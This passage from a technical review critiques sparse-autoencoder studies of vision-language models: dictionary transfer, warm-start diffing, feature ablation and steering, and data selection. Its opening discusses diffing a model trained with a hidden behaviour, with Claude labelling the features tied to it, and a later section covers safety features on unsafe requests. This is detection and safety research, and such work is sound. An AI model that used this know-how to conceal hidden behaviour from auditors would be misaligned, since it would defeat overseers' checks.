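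For 169 features, the cosine similarity between old and new directions was below 0.7 both when the model changed with the new data already in place and when the data changed with the new model already in place. Claude read each feature's top examples and linked 12 per cent of these features to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen features.

They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent of random features. Most of these features responded to single words in the new data, and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. New data alone can therefore change the direction of features that look relevant. Similarly, when a dictionary is trained on photographs with questions, a feature's direction may change simply because the questions are worded differently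 from ordinary text.

### Text dictionaries before and after multimodal training

Lou and colleagues trained one dictionary on Mistral-7B and another on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which is built on Mistral-7B. They trained both on layer 16 activations, with the same settings and the same 100,000 samples from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The two dictionaries had nearly the same loss in every test, whichever model they were applied to and whether or not the input included images.

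This agrees with work on chat tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that a dictionary trained on the original model worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. The original model's dictionary also failed on tokens with unusually long activation vectors, which made up less than 1 per cent of the activations but caused errors that spread to later tokens. So a text dictionary often still works after the model is trained further, but researchers need to check this for each model.

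Lou and colleagues' result suggests that multimodal training didn't make the text activations much harder to describe, but dictionaries with nearly equal losses can still contain different features. Paulo and Belrose showed that even two dictionaries trained on the same model can share few features. To estimate how many features multimodal training changed, one could match the features of the Mistral and LLaVA-NeXT dictionaries, then compare the number of matches with that for two Mistral dictionaries trained from different starting values.

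### The gain from image-text data

Lou and colleagues trained their third dictionary, also for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, on Obelics, the web documents with images. They report that training on image-text data cut the loss to 38.3 per cent of the text dictionary's on multimodal models and to 50.6 per cent on language models without images. They conclude that dictionaries trained only on text can't adequately capture a multimodal model's activations.

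The paper doesn't make clear what these percentages measure. It defines the loss as squared reconstruction error, but its charts also give a loss for the unmodified model, which would have no reconstruction error. The charts therefore probably show how well the model predicts the next token with the reconstructions inserted. If so, the percentages are hard to interpret without the model's normal loss. For example, if the normal loss were 2.0, losses of 2.3 with the image-text dictionary and 6.0 with the text dictionary would give a ratio of 38 per cent, although the text dictionary would have added 13 times as much loss.

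The dictionaries also differ in their number of active features per token:

| Model | L0, trained on the Pile | L0, trained on Obelics |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

On LLaVA-NeXT, the image-text dictionary had twice as many active features as the text-only one, which would lower its error even if its features were no better. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction of more than 60 per cent. In the Gemma Scope dictionary tested on Wikipedia articles, doubling the number of active features reduced the FVU by only about a sixth, although that is a different model and measure.

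Chameleon's text dictionary wasn't sparse. It had six times as many active features as the residual stream has dimensions, and its reconstructions were worse than replacing the activations with zeros. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of image tokens in its training data. The text dictionary for Anole, a variant of Chameleon that can also generate images, also did worse than zeros, but it had only 62.1 active features. Missing image tokens may explain the bad reconstructions, but not the 400-fold difference in active features between two such similar models. Chameleon's text dictionary may have trained badly. If the 38.3 per cent is an average that includes Chameleon and Anole, it overstates the gain for LLaVA-NeXT.

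The two datasets differ in their text as well as their images, and the result on language models without images suggests that the difference in text matters a lot. Mistral-7B receives no image tokens, so features for image tokens can't have halved the loss there. More likely reasons are more active features and text closer to the test data. If these also halved the loss on LLaVA-NeXT, images would account only for the further drop from 50.6 to 38.3 per cent, about a quarter of what remained. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different models and perhaps different test data.

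The missing control is a dictionary trained on Obelics with the images removed. A convincing test would involve training three dictionaries on LLaVA-NeXT activations, one each for the Pile, Obelics text and complete Obelics documents, and adjusting them to the same L0. It would also involve comparing their errors on held-out data from all three sources, separately for image and text tokens. The difference in error between the two Obelics dictionaries would measure the contribution of the images.

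### Warm start and masked training

Naghashyar and colleagues (February 2026) and Batra and colleagues (August 2026) applied stage-wise diffing to vision-language models. They wanted to know which of the language model's existing features multimodal training had altered. Their procedure for each layer was:

1. Take the published text dictionary for the original language model, such as Llama Scope for LLaVA-MORE.
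2. Run the vision-language model on 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2 and record its activations.
3. Continue training the dictionary on these activations, counting errors only at the chosen tokens.
4. Compare each feature's decoder direction before and after.
5. Measure how active the feature is when the input contains an image.

The comparison in step 4 is the cosine similarity between the old and new directions of feature $i$:

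$$c_i = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{old}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{new}}}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{old}}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{new}}\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the direction stayed the same, and lower values mean that it turned.

For LLaVA-MORE, Naghashyar and colleagues trained four versions, which reached the following errors on held-out data:

| Tokens in the loss | Starting point | Mean FVU over layers | Range over layers | Training tokens |
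|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama Scope | 0.005 | 0.000–0.037 | 3.2 million |
| All | Llama Scope | 0.032 | 0.013–0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Image | Llama Scope | 0.037 | 0.017–0.123 | 28.4 million |
| All | random values | 0.050 | 0.020–0.198 | 31.6 million |

The text and image errors were probably measured on different tokens. If 90 per cent of tokens are image tokens and both kinds have similar variance, errors of 0.037 on image tokens and 0.005 on text tokens give an overall error of 0.9 × 0.037 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.034. This is close to the 0.032 for the version trained on all tokens. So the table shows that text tokens were easier to reconstruct than image tokens, not that training on text tokens gives a better dictionary for both.

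An FVU of 0.005 with only 50 active features is also suspiciously low, given that the Gemma Scope dictionary had about 0.2 on Wikipedia articles. The prompts' fixed wording is easy to reconstruct, and the mask may include the first token, whose extremely long vector would lower the FVU. Computing the FVU without the first token and the fixed wording would measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the questions.

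The right way to measure the benefit of the warm start is to compare the two versions trained on all tokens. Starting from Llama Scope lowered the FVU by 36 per cent, from 0.050 to 0.032. Longer training would probably remove part of this advantage, because Lou and colleagues used about four times as many tokens to train a dictionary with random starting values.

The loss mask also affected how far the features' decoder directions rotated. With the loss on text tokens only, they stayed close to the originals in every layer. When the loss included image tokens, they rotated strongly in the early layers and much less in later ones. This is consistent with the finding that text dictionaries represent image tokens poorly in the early layers of LLaVA-type models. Both groups used the text-token version for their comparisons, because a feature's old and new directions are comparable only if the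 feature stays recognisable.

Training the dictionary only on text-token activations is sensible, but it limits conclusions about images, because the dictionary can learn about a picture only from what attention has moved to those tokens. Every question follows an image, so these aren't text-only runs, and a feature active at the word "bus" may respond to the word, the photograph or both.

The procedure also switches from the original model and ordinary text to the multimodal model and VQAv2 without either of the intermediate steps in Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design. A feature could therefore have turned because of multimodal training, the images, or the wording of VQAv2 questions. Batra and colleagues attribute the changes to multimodal training, but to show this they would need another control that continues training Llama Scope on the original Llama 3.1 with the same questions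 and no images. If a feature turns just as far there, the questions are enough to explain the change. This control would take only about 3 million tokens. Repeating it on LLaVA-MORE, still without images, would separate the effect of the tuned weights from that of the images.

### Adapted features

Batra and colleagues call a feature adapted if it meets two conditions. Its cosine similarity has to be among the lowest 25 per cent, and its "visual energy", the average of its squared activation on inputs with images, has to exceed a small threshold. About 5, 20 and 13 per cent of features qualified in the three models:

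| Model | Adapted features | Active enough among the 25 per cent that turned most |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | about 5% | about 20% |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 20% | about 80% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 13% | about 52% |

These shares are a poor measure of how much multimodal training changed the features. The cut-off always selects a quarter of the features, even if all of them hardly moved, so the share can never exceed 25 per cent. The differences between the models come entirely from the activity condition, as the last column shows. Batra and colleagues describe the 5 per cent as consistent with earlier findings that most features survive fine-tuning. But at least 75 per cent of features would count as unadapted under this cut-off, whatever had happened to them.

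Their appendix contains a more informative count. For every feature in the PaliGemma 2 dictionaries, they searched the whole original dictionary of the same layer for the closest direction, and not only the feature's old position:

| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 410,709 | 96.41% |
| Turned but kept its position | 14,295 | 3.36% |
| Moved to another position | 0 | 0.00% |
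| No good match in the original dictionary | 971 | 0.23% |

Only 15,266 features had changed direction noticeably or had no good match, while about 85,000 counted as adapted. At least 82 per cent of the adapted features therefore also count as preserved in this table. The two results are compatible because the 25 per cent cut-off for PaliGemma 2 was a cosine similarity of 0.881, an angle of about 28 degrees, and many features just below that similarity still closely resemble their originals.

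No features moved, which confirms that comparing features at the same position in the two dictionaries is valid. The lack of movement is also expected after a short training run that starts from an existing dictionary, since nothing would cause two features to swap places.

Because few features turned, relabelling could take far fewer requests to a language model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that new labels for Gemma 2 2B's dictionaries would take about half a million requests. Relabelling only the 15,266 changed features would take about 3 per cent as many, plus a check on a sample of the preserved ones.

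A feature's meaning can change even if its decoder direction doesn't. Suppose multimodal training teaches the model to write the existing "bus" direction into the text tokens whenever the photograph shows a bus. The feature would now respond to pictures, though its decoder direction need not have turned. A search for turned directions would miss this feature, although it is the kind one would want to find. Comparing when each feature is active, with and without the image, would detect the change.

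A feature's direction can also turn partly at random. If two training runs each moved a feature to a similarity of 0.881 with its starting direction, but in unrelated ways, the two results would have a similarity of about $0.881^2 \approx 0.78$. The ten main spatial features average 0.98, well above that. The same test on all 85,000 adapted features would show how many of the others turned for a consistent reason.

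### Visual energy and the role of the picture

A feature can have high visual energy without responding to images. Naghashyar and colleagues compute visual energy at the text tokens, and neither group subtracts the feature's activity on text-only runs, so a feature for question marks would have high visual energy if every question came with a photograph. Both papers nevertheless present the measure as a preference for visual input.

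Batra and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't separate the effects of image and text. They therefore kept the text of PaliGemma 2's inputs fixed and replaced the images, using 300 samples for each of the features in their main results. Average activation changed as follows:

| Features for | Another photograph | Plain gray image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
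| Unsafe requests | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text in images | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

They take this as confirmation that the features depend on the image. The features do respond to it, but the spatial ones keep about 92 per cent of their average activation when the image is plain gray, so most of their activity apparently comes from the question. The remaining few per cent could still determine the answer, and we can't tell from averages whether it does. A better test would ask the same question about two photographs, one with a bus to the left of a tree and one with the bus to the right, and check whether the activation differs.

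To try to remove features that respond only to particular words, Batra and colleagues also replaced the questions with neutral prompts and kept features that stayed active on at least one of them. About 60 per cent of the spatial candidates passed. The five spatial prompts avoid words like "left" and "above", but they all ask about arrangement, layout or position, so a feature that responds to such questions could pass without using the image. The test is stricter for text reading and safety, where the prompts ask only for a general description of the image.

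### The dictionary trained from scratch

Batra and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training on multimodal activations would have found the same spatial features. They trained a dictionary for LLaVA-MORE from random values and selected ten features that were more active on spatial questions than on general ones. Removing these features raised accuracy on VSR, a dataset of images with statements about spatial relations, by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and none of the ten changed it by more than 1.4 points. Removing ten features found with the warm start lowered accuracy by an average of 10.11 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that training a dictionary directly on a vision-language model isn't enough to recover the features that matter.

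The ten features were a poor choice, however. All came from layer 5 and were active on every VSR sample, so they couldn't distinguish one relation from another. They ranked highest because of how the odds ratio works. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens in spatial questions and a share $q$ in general ones, its odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

which becomes extremely large as $p$ approaches 1. Two made-up features illustrate the problem:

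| Feature | Active on spatial questions | Active on general questions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always active | 99.9% | 94% | 64 |
| Mostly active on "left of" | 30% | 5% | 8 |

Both features pass Batra and colleagues' thresholds (an odds ratio of at least 3 and a difference of at least 5 percentage points), but the less useful one ranks much higher. With the warm start, the adapted-feature conditions filter out many of these less useful features. This filter can't be applied to a dictionary trained from random values, because it has no earlier directions to compare with. The ranking also does badly without the filter on PaliGemma 2's warm-started dictionary, where removing the selected features damaged general question answering even more than spatial reasoning.

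The control therefore shows that this selection method fails without a warm start, but the dictionary may still have useful spatial features. The two dictionaries were also trained with different losses. The warm-started dictionary's loss covered only text tokens, while the randomly initialized dictionary's loss covered all tokens, about 90 per cent of which were image tokens. The removal test changed only text tokens.

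A fairer control would use the same text-token mask and train until both dictionaries have the same error on text tokens. Researchers could then search the new dictionary for features with directions and activations similar to those of the ten known spatial features. If there are good matches and removing them lowers VSR accuracy, ordinary training did learn the features, and the warm start only made them easier to find. If there are none, Batra and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger.

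### PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning

To find out when the spatial features became important, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from two versions of PaliGemma 2. One was the pretrained version, and the other had gone through instruction tuning as well. They measured each feature on the VSR samples for the relation it seemed to encode. The table gives five of the ten and the average of all ten:

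| Relation | Change in accuracy, pretrained | Change in accuracy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.08 | −30.62 |
| Close to | −7.53 | −18.28 |
| Ahead of | −10.26 | −10.26 |
| Behind | +1.55 | −8.04 |
| Facing | +3.27 | −6.86 |
| Average of all ten | −3.16 | −12.34 |

The average effect of removal was about four times as large after instruction tuning. For "behind" and "facing", removal slightly improved accuracy before tuning and lowered it afterwards. Batra and colleagues infer that the model acquired these two abilities during multimodal training rather than inheriting them.

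The experiment compares two versions of PaliGemma 2, so it can't show what the text-only language model lacked. The pretrained version already has an image encoder and a projector, and lacks only the instruction tuning. The text-only model is Gemma 2 2B, which Batra and colleagues didn't test here. An increase between the two PaliGemma versions could occur whether Gemma 2 already had the spatial features or multimodal pretraining created them.

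Even as a comparison of the two PaliGemma versions, the result has other possible explanations. The directions come from a dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned version. If the pretrained version represents "behind" along a somewhat different direction, removing the instruction-tuned version's direction would leave much of the pretrained version's intact, and the effect would look too small. The pretrained version may also be worse at answering yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50, can fall only 3 points before it reaches chance. Reporting the accuracy before removal and repeating the test with directions from a dictionary trained on the pretrained version would address both problems.

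Some of the relations also seem to have few samples. A drop of 10.26 points matches 4 changed answers out of 39. If the "ahead of" set has only 39 samples, its identical results before and after tuning are weak evidence that the feature's role stayed the same.

One could test whether Gemma 2 had these features by asking it spatial questions in text, such as "The bus is to the left of the tree. Is the tree to the left of the bus?", while removing each feature's original Gemma Scope direction. If accuracy falls, the language model already used that direction for spatial relations, and multimodal training may only have connected it to images. If accuracy doesn't change, the feature probably gained its role later. The original dictionary's labels for the same ten features would be a quick first check.

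### Crosscoders

An alternative to the warm start is a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models at once, with a separate decoder vector in each model for every feature. Features that only one model uses should have a decoder vector close to zero in the other. Batra and colleagues preferred a warm start because they were looking for rarely active features, to which crosscoders may be less sensitive. The crosscoder that Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used on their misbehaving model found the relevant features but didn't separate them from many unrelated changes.

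Features that appear to belong to only one model also need checking. Minder, Dumas and Nanda found in *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* (2025) that training crosscoders with an L1 penalty made some features falsely appear exclusive to the chat model, and that switching to BatchTopK solved the problem. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that exclusive features tend to activate on many tokens and have several unrelated meanings.

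To compare a vision-language model with its original language model, a crosscoder needs activations from both on the same tokens. This is easy with text-only inputs, which can be used to study how multimodal training changed the processing of text. Including images would require feeding the projector's output to the original language model too. If that model can't process the image tokens properly, the crosscoder will find many features exclusive to the multimodal model. Some of these might only reflect a mismatch between the projector and the original model, so it would be best to start with the model from LLaVA's first training stage.

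## Testing whether the features cause the model's answers

To test whether a feature is enough to change the model's answer, researchers increase the feature's activation while the model runs. To test whether the answer depends on the feature, they remove it. A feature can pass one test and fail the other.

### Four interventions

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector at one token, $f_i$ the activation of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction, here with length 1.

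| Intervention | New vector | Tokens changed | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping to a value $c$ | $\mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | usually all | an unrelated feature clamped to the same value |
| Adding the direction | $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | image or text tokens, depending on the study | a random direction of the same length |
| Projecting it out | $\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ | text tokens | other features that are about as active |
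| Estimating by gradients | unchanged | none | real removal of the top-ranked features |

The clamping formula, from *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), changes only the feature's own part of the vector. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the whole vector with the dictionary's reconstruction after setting feature $i$ to $c$. That also deletes everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which can change the answer by itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of text models, avoids this by adding the reconstruction error back. Experiments that use the plain reconstruction need an extra control run with the reconstruction and no clamped feature.

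Zhang and colleagues also set the feature's value before TopK selects the active features. Setting an active feature to zero therefore lets the 257th-ranked feature become active, and the output may change because of the feature that was removed or the one that replaced it.

Projecting a direction out removes more than clamping the feature to zero. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), which also covers text models, subtracts $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, which leaves tokens unchanged where the feature is inactive. Projection changes those tokens too. In the made-up bus example, "grass" was inactive, but the dot product of its direction with the vector was −0.82. Projecting that direction out turns (3.1, 1.3, 1.65) into about (2.61, 1.96, 1.65), which lowers the dot product for "bus" from 3.10 to 2.61.

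A randomly chosen feature is often inactive on the test inputs, so ablating it is too weak a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses 20 control ablations per test, each on a set of similarly active features that is the same size as the tested set.

For the gradient method, let $m$ be the model's score for one possible next token minus its score for another, such as "yes" and "no". Setting feature $i$ to zero at token $t$ changes $m$ by about

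$$\Delta m \approx -f_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_{i,t}}$$

Measuring this exactly for 256 active features on each of 640 tokens would take 163,840 runs. The gradients give all the estimates after one forward and one backward pass, but they assume that $m$ changes in proportion to the activation. If a feature's activation is far above the level needed to produce the answer, a small change makes no difference and the estimate is close to zero, even if removing the feature would change the answer.

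### Happiness, greed and 100 objects

Zhang and colleagues found a feature for happiness by giving LLaVA-NeXT-8B a picture of a joyful scene and looking through the most active features. The happiness feature ranked 78th, behind many features for simple visual properties such as colour and shape. When they asked the model about its feelings, it replied that it had none, but it expressed happiness when they clamped the feature to a high value.

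Another feature was active on pictures of eating and on the word "hungry" written in an image. When the researchers clamped its activation to 50 and asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the model wrote about a greedy man who wanted as much money as possible.

These examples show that features active on image tokens can influence text on related but more abstract subjects. The researchers steered with thousands of features and picked out interesting cases, so the examples don't show how often this works. They also clamped the features at all tokens, so the changes at text tokens could account for the whole effect. A researcher could test whether the model uses the happiness feature when it describes a joyful photograph by setting the feature to zero at the image tokens and checking whether the description becomes less cheerful.

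The test on a white image is more representative. The researchers clamped 100 object features, and only 11 changed the answer, so the true share could be from about 6 to 19 per cent. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered answers at 6.36 out of 10 for selected cases, compared with 2.02 for a random selection, so steering can produce relevant text when it works.

The other 89 features may still matter on ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other features can suppress the effect of a clamped one, and the result also depends on the prompt. Removing each feature from photographs that do contain its object would be a useful second test.

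### The Bolivia question

Zhang and colleagues also used gradients to look for the cause of a wrong answer. Their example comes from HallusionBench, a benchmark designed to expose hallucinations. Given a map that doesn't show Bolivia, the model answered "yes" to a question about Bolivia and the Amazon Basin.

The researchers estimated how much each feature at each token favoured "yes" over "no". At the image tokens, the ten most influential features mostly pointed to the map's legend, country names and other lettering, so the model seemed to be using the right parts of the map. In the question, the token "Bolivia" contributed most, but "Amazon Basin" and even "to" and "the" also favoured "yes". The researchers conclude that the model could read the map, but the question led it to answer partly from what it already knew.

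They then tried to steer the model towards the text in the image by clamping two features that respond to written words, one for "Barcelona" on street signs and one for "Los" on traffic signs. In both cases the model stopped answering "yes".

The attribution is less informative than it seems, because the token "Bolivia" would probably contribute a lot to any answer to this question, including a correct one. Repeating the analysis with a map that shows Bolivia would give a baseline. The new answers weren't entirely right. With "Barcelona" clamped, the model wrote that Bolivia "is not shown in its entirety". With "Los" clamped, it wrote that the map wasn't enough to answer the question, then went back to what is known about Bolivia.

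It is also unclear why a feature for "Barcelona" should help. Clamping any feature strongly enough might disrupt the model's habit of answering "yes". On 100 questions from the benchmark, clamping a single feature improved 9 answers, made 2 worse and left 89 unchanged. If each changed answer were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least this favourable would occur about 3 per cent of the time. That is moderate evidence that clamping helps, but not that it helps by making the model use the image. Clamping the chair feature to the same value on the same questions would test this.

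### Steering vectors and the erased image tokens

Rajaram and colleagues started with directions that they knew affected the output, then checked whether the dictionary contained them. For two ImageNet classes, they averaged the residual stream over the image tokens of each class and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector at all the image tokens of a picture from one class moved the model's description towards the other. When they steered a farm photograph with hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which is still an outdoor scene.

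They approximated each steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ with a small set $S$ of decoder directions:

$$\mathbf{v} \approx \sum_{i \in S} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

An optimiser chose the features and their coefficients to get a high cosine similarity with the original steering vector while using few features. Fewer than 100 features were enough for a good approximation, and as few as 20 steered about as well as the original vector. Random vectors were much harder to approximate, and neurons worked less well than features. Features with positive coefficients were active on the class the vector steers towards, and those with negative coefficients on the class it steers away from.

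This is good evidence that the dictionary covers directions the model uses, but it is less informative about individual features. The optimiser picks whichever directions best rebuild a vector that already works, and it can use negative coefficients, although a feature's activation is never negative. In one published example, a single feature did have a clear effect. When the researchers activated a water feature on all the image tokens of a picture of a cannon on dry land, the model described a moat filled with water.

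Steering worked best in the early layers, which fits the finding that zeroing the image tokens after layer 12 makes almost no difference. The zeroing experiment scored only coherence, so the model may still take some details from the image tokens in later layers. Zeroing them at layer 16 and asking about colours, numbers and lettering would show how much detail it still takes from them.

Image tokens have only a weak influence in later layers, which is a problem for claims about shared features because Rajaram and colleagues found the most sharing in those layers. Yang and colleagues also report that features for combined visual and semantic concepts emerge only in the higher layers of Gemma 3 4B. A layer-20 "bus" feature can be active on both the picture and the word, and have an accurate label, even though its activity on the picture has no influence on the answer.

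The same feature may still matter at the text tokens, because by then they contain information from the image. The right test for late shared features is therefore to change them at the text tokens, using prompts that don't mention the object. If removing the "bus" feature there stops the model from naming the bus in a photograph, the feature helps turn the picture into words.

The pattern also suggests why text-derived vectors steered image tokens no better than random vectors did. In early layers, the directions for images and text may be too different. In late layers they are more alike, but changing the image tokens no longer has much effect. Text-derived vectors would then fail at every depth, even if late features had the same meaning for images and text. VISTA's object edits suggest that text directions can work on early image tokens if the projector has learned to fit them. Shu and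 Li's interventions on matched pairs are a more direct test of whether images and text share features than activation counts are.

### Removing spatial features

Batra and colleagues found spatial features by comparing dictionaries from before and after multimodal training, then tested whether models need them. They projected out one feature's direction at a time, at text tokens only. They did this in every layer, at the outputs of the attention block, the MLP and the layer as a whole, to stop later layers from adding the direction back.

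They measured accuracy on VSR, on general questions from VQAv2, and on VSR statements about non-spatial relations such as "wears" and "holds". All changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Features | Average change on VSR | Range on VSR | Largest change on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 | −6.4 to −15.5 | −0.8 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 | −6.9 to −30.6 | −1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | −14.6 | −12.3 to −17.1 | −1.5 |

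Accuracy on the non-spatial statements changed by at most 2.7 points. As a further control, the researchers removed ten random features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2. This lowered VSR accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, so the projection procedure does little harm by itself. But the random features weren't matched for activity, so we can't infer from this control how removing an equally active feature unrelated to space would affect accuracy.

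The averages cover only the top features, ranked by how much accuracy dropped, out of about 1,400 candidates in PaliGemma 2. If Batra and colleagues chose the features by that drop, the average for all candidates could be much smaller. The drops are unlikely to be just noise, since no random feature lowered accuracy by more than 2 points.

### Features chosen by activity alone

Batra and colleagues also compared several ways of selecting the features. All of these results are for PaliGemma 2 with the same dictionary:

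| Selection rule | Change on VSR | Change on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, and active on inputs with images | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| The same as the second row, and active on neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, and adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All conditions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing features chosen by activity does the most damage on VSR, but it damages general question answering (VQAv2) even more, so these features must be important for much more than spatial relations. Requiring them to be active with images or neutral prompts barely reduces this damage. The VQAv2 loss disappears only when selection is limited to adapted features, whose directions must also have turned. Studies that remove features should therefore report results on a general benchmark as well as the target task.

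The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The full method only adds the neutral-prompt test to the conditions in the row above, and about 60 per cent of spatial candidates pass that test. If the features that pass lower accuracy by 12.3 points on average and the others do nothing, the features in the row above should lower it by about 0.6 × 12.3 = 7.4 points, but they lower it by only 1.0. The researchers probably also ranked the candidates differently in the two rows. If the last row contains the features with the largest measured effects, the comparison is biased towards the full method. A fair comparison would rank the candidates in the same way for every rule and measure their effects on new samples.

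### Testing each feature on its own strongest samples

Each feature has its own VSR test set, made from the samples on which it is most active. Naghashyar and colleagues used the same design and found average drops of 9 to 16 points. The design is reasonable because a feature for "left of" shouldn't affect statements about "above". But it means that the drop of 30.6 points for "right side of" was measured only on the samples where that feature is most active. The drop on all statements about that relation could be smaller, and the drop on spatial questions in general could be smaller still.

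The design may also exaggerate how specific the features are. Projection changes a vector more when the feature is stronger. Suppose the component along a spatial feature's direction is 8 on that feature's test samples and 0.5 on an average VQAv2 question. The intervention is then 16 times as large on the test samples, so we would expect a smaller effect on VQAv2 even if the feature had no special connection to space. The random features don't correct for this, because Batra and colleagues tested them on the spatial features' samples rather than on the samples where the random features were strongest.

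A stricter test would select VSR statements by their annotated relation, leave out any samples used to find the feature, and test each control feature on the samples that activate it most strongly. It would also include VQAv2 questions on which the spatial feature is about as active as it is on VSR. If accuracy on those questions did not drop, there would be much stronger evidence that the feature's role is specifically spatial.

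Even a specifically spatial feature could be needed to process the text rather than the picture. VSR statements name the relation, and most of these features' activity seems to come from the text. Removing the feature may stop the model from understanding "above" in the statement while leaving its information about the picture intact.

### Text reading and unsafe requests

Batra and colleagues applied the same method to two other abilities of PaliGemma 2. Removing each of five features for reading text lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points (16.9 on average) on the matching category of OCRBench, a benchmark for reading text in images. Scores on general question answering changed by at most 1.6 points.

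To test safety, they used VLSBench, in which a request is recognisably harmful only in combination with the image. Another model judged whether each response went along with the unsafe action. Removing the top feature in each of six categories, such as violence and privacy, reduced the share of such responses by 18 to 28 points. The average reduction across all 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points, which is less than half the average for those six but still substantial for one feature.

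Some of the candidates made the model produce incoherent text instead of refusing, and the researchers had to filter these out afterwards. Incoherent text could count as a success because it doesn't help with an unsafe action either. Their control on harmless requests checks only whether the model starts to produce unsafe responses, not whether it still answers those requests helpfully, which would also be useful to know.

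A feature that the model needs isn't necessarily a good one to steer with. Batra and colleagues tried to improve spatial accuracy in the pretrained version of PaliGemma 2 by adding directions at text tokens:

| What they added | Average change on VSR |
|---|---|
| One feature direction | +2.6 |
| All ten feature directions | +3.7 |
| A steering vector at one layer | +9.0 |
| Steering vectors at several layers | +10.8 |
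| The same, plus one feature direction | +12.6 |

The steering vectors are differences between average activations on positive and negative examples, as in Rajaram and colleagues' experiment. They work much better than the features alone. Removing one direction can break a computation that depends on many, but adding it supplies only one of them.

### Tracing a feature back to the image

Gradients can also show how information from the image reaches a feature. Batra and colleagues compared a normal run with one in which an average image-token vector replaced every image token at the input. For each attention head $h$, they estimated its contribution to a feature's component at the text tokens:

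$$s_h = \left|\left(\mathbf{z}_h^{\text{normal}} - \mathbf{z}_h^{\text{average}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \mathbf{z}_h}\right|$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_h$ is the head's output, and $m$ is now the feature's component instead of a difference between answers. They average the score over text tokens and samples. A small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, scored much higher than the rest. One head in layer 13 of LLaVA-MORE attended to the relevant parts of the image for several questions about objects on top of each other.

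The score is an absolute value, so a head that suppresses the feature can score as high as one that strengthens it. The score also depends on the gradient approximation, so checking a head's effect would require replacing the head's output with the one from the average-image run and measuring the feature again.

Yang and colleagues trace complete paths from image to answer. They replace each MLP in Gemma 3 4B with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. They hold the attention patterns fixed so they can calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of tracing on captions and finds that nouns and adjectives describing visible things depend on a few image regions.

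Such paths are more informative than a list of influential features, but they don't explain why the model attended to those regions, because the attention patterns are held fixed. Yang and colleagues also run their interventions in the model with transcoders and judge the changes by inspection. Confirming a path would require repeating the intervention in the original model and counting how often the answer changes as predicted.

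### Choosing training data with SAE-V

Lou and colleagues put their features to practical use by selecting training data with them. They train the vision-language model only on the examples whose active features have the highest total cross-modal weight. The main experiment used 40,000 examples from Align-Anything, a dataset of questions about images with preferred and rejected answers, and measured the result on LLaVA-Bench. The best published results are:

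| Model and training data | Filter | Data kept | Score | Relative to all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Align-Anything | cross-modal weight | 20% | 104.20 | 108% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Align-Anything | number of features active on both images and text | 50% | 108.17 | 115% |
| Chameleon-7B, Align-Anything | cross-modal weight | 70% | 52.13 | 120% |
| Chameleon-7B, RLAIF-V | cross-modal weight | 10% | 54.23 | 125% |

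Lou and colleagues claim more than 110 per cent of full-data performance with less than half the data, but only the last of these four results meets both conditions. The first two percentages imply different full-data scores for the same model and dataset, about 96.5 and 94, so at least one percentage must be slightly wrong. Each result is also the best from several proportions of the data, which favours lucky runs. Choosing the proportion on one benchmark and reporting the score on another would avoid this.

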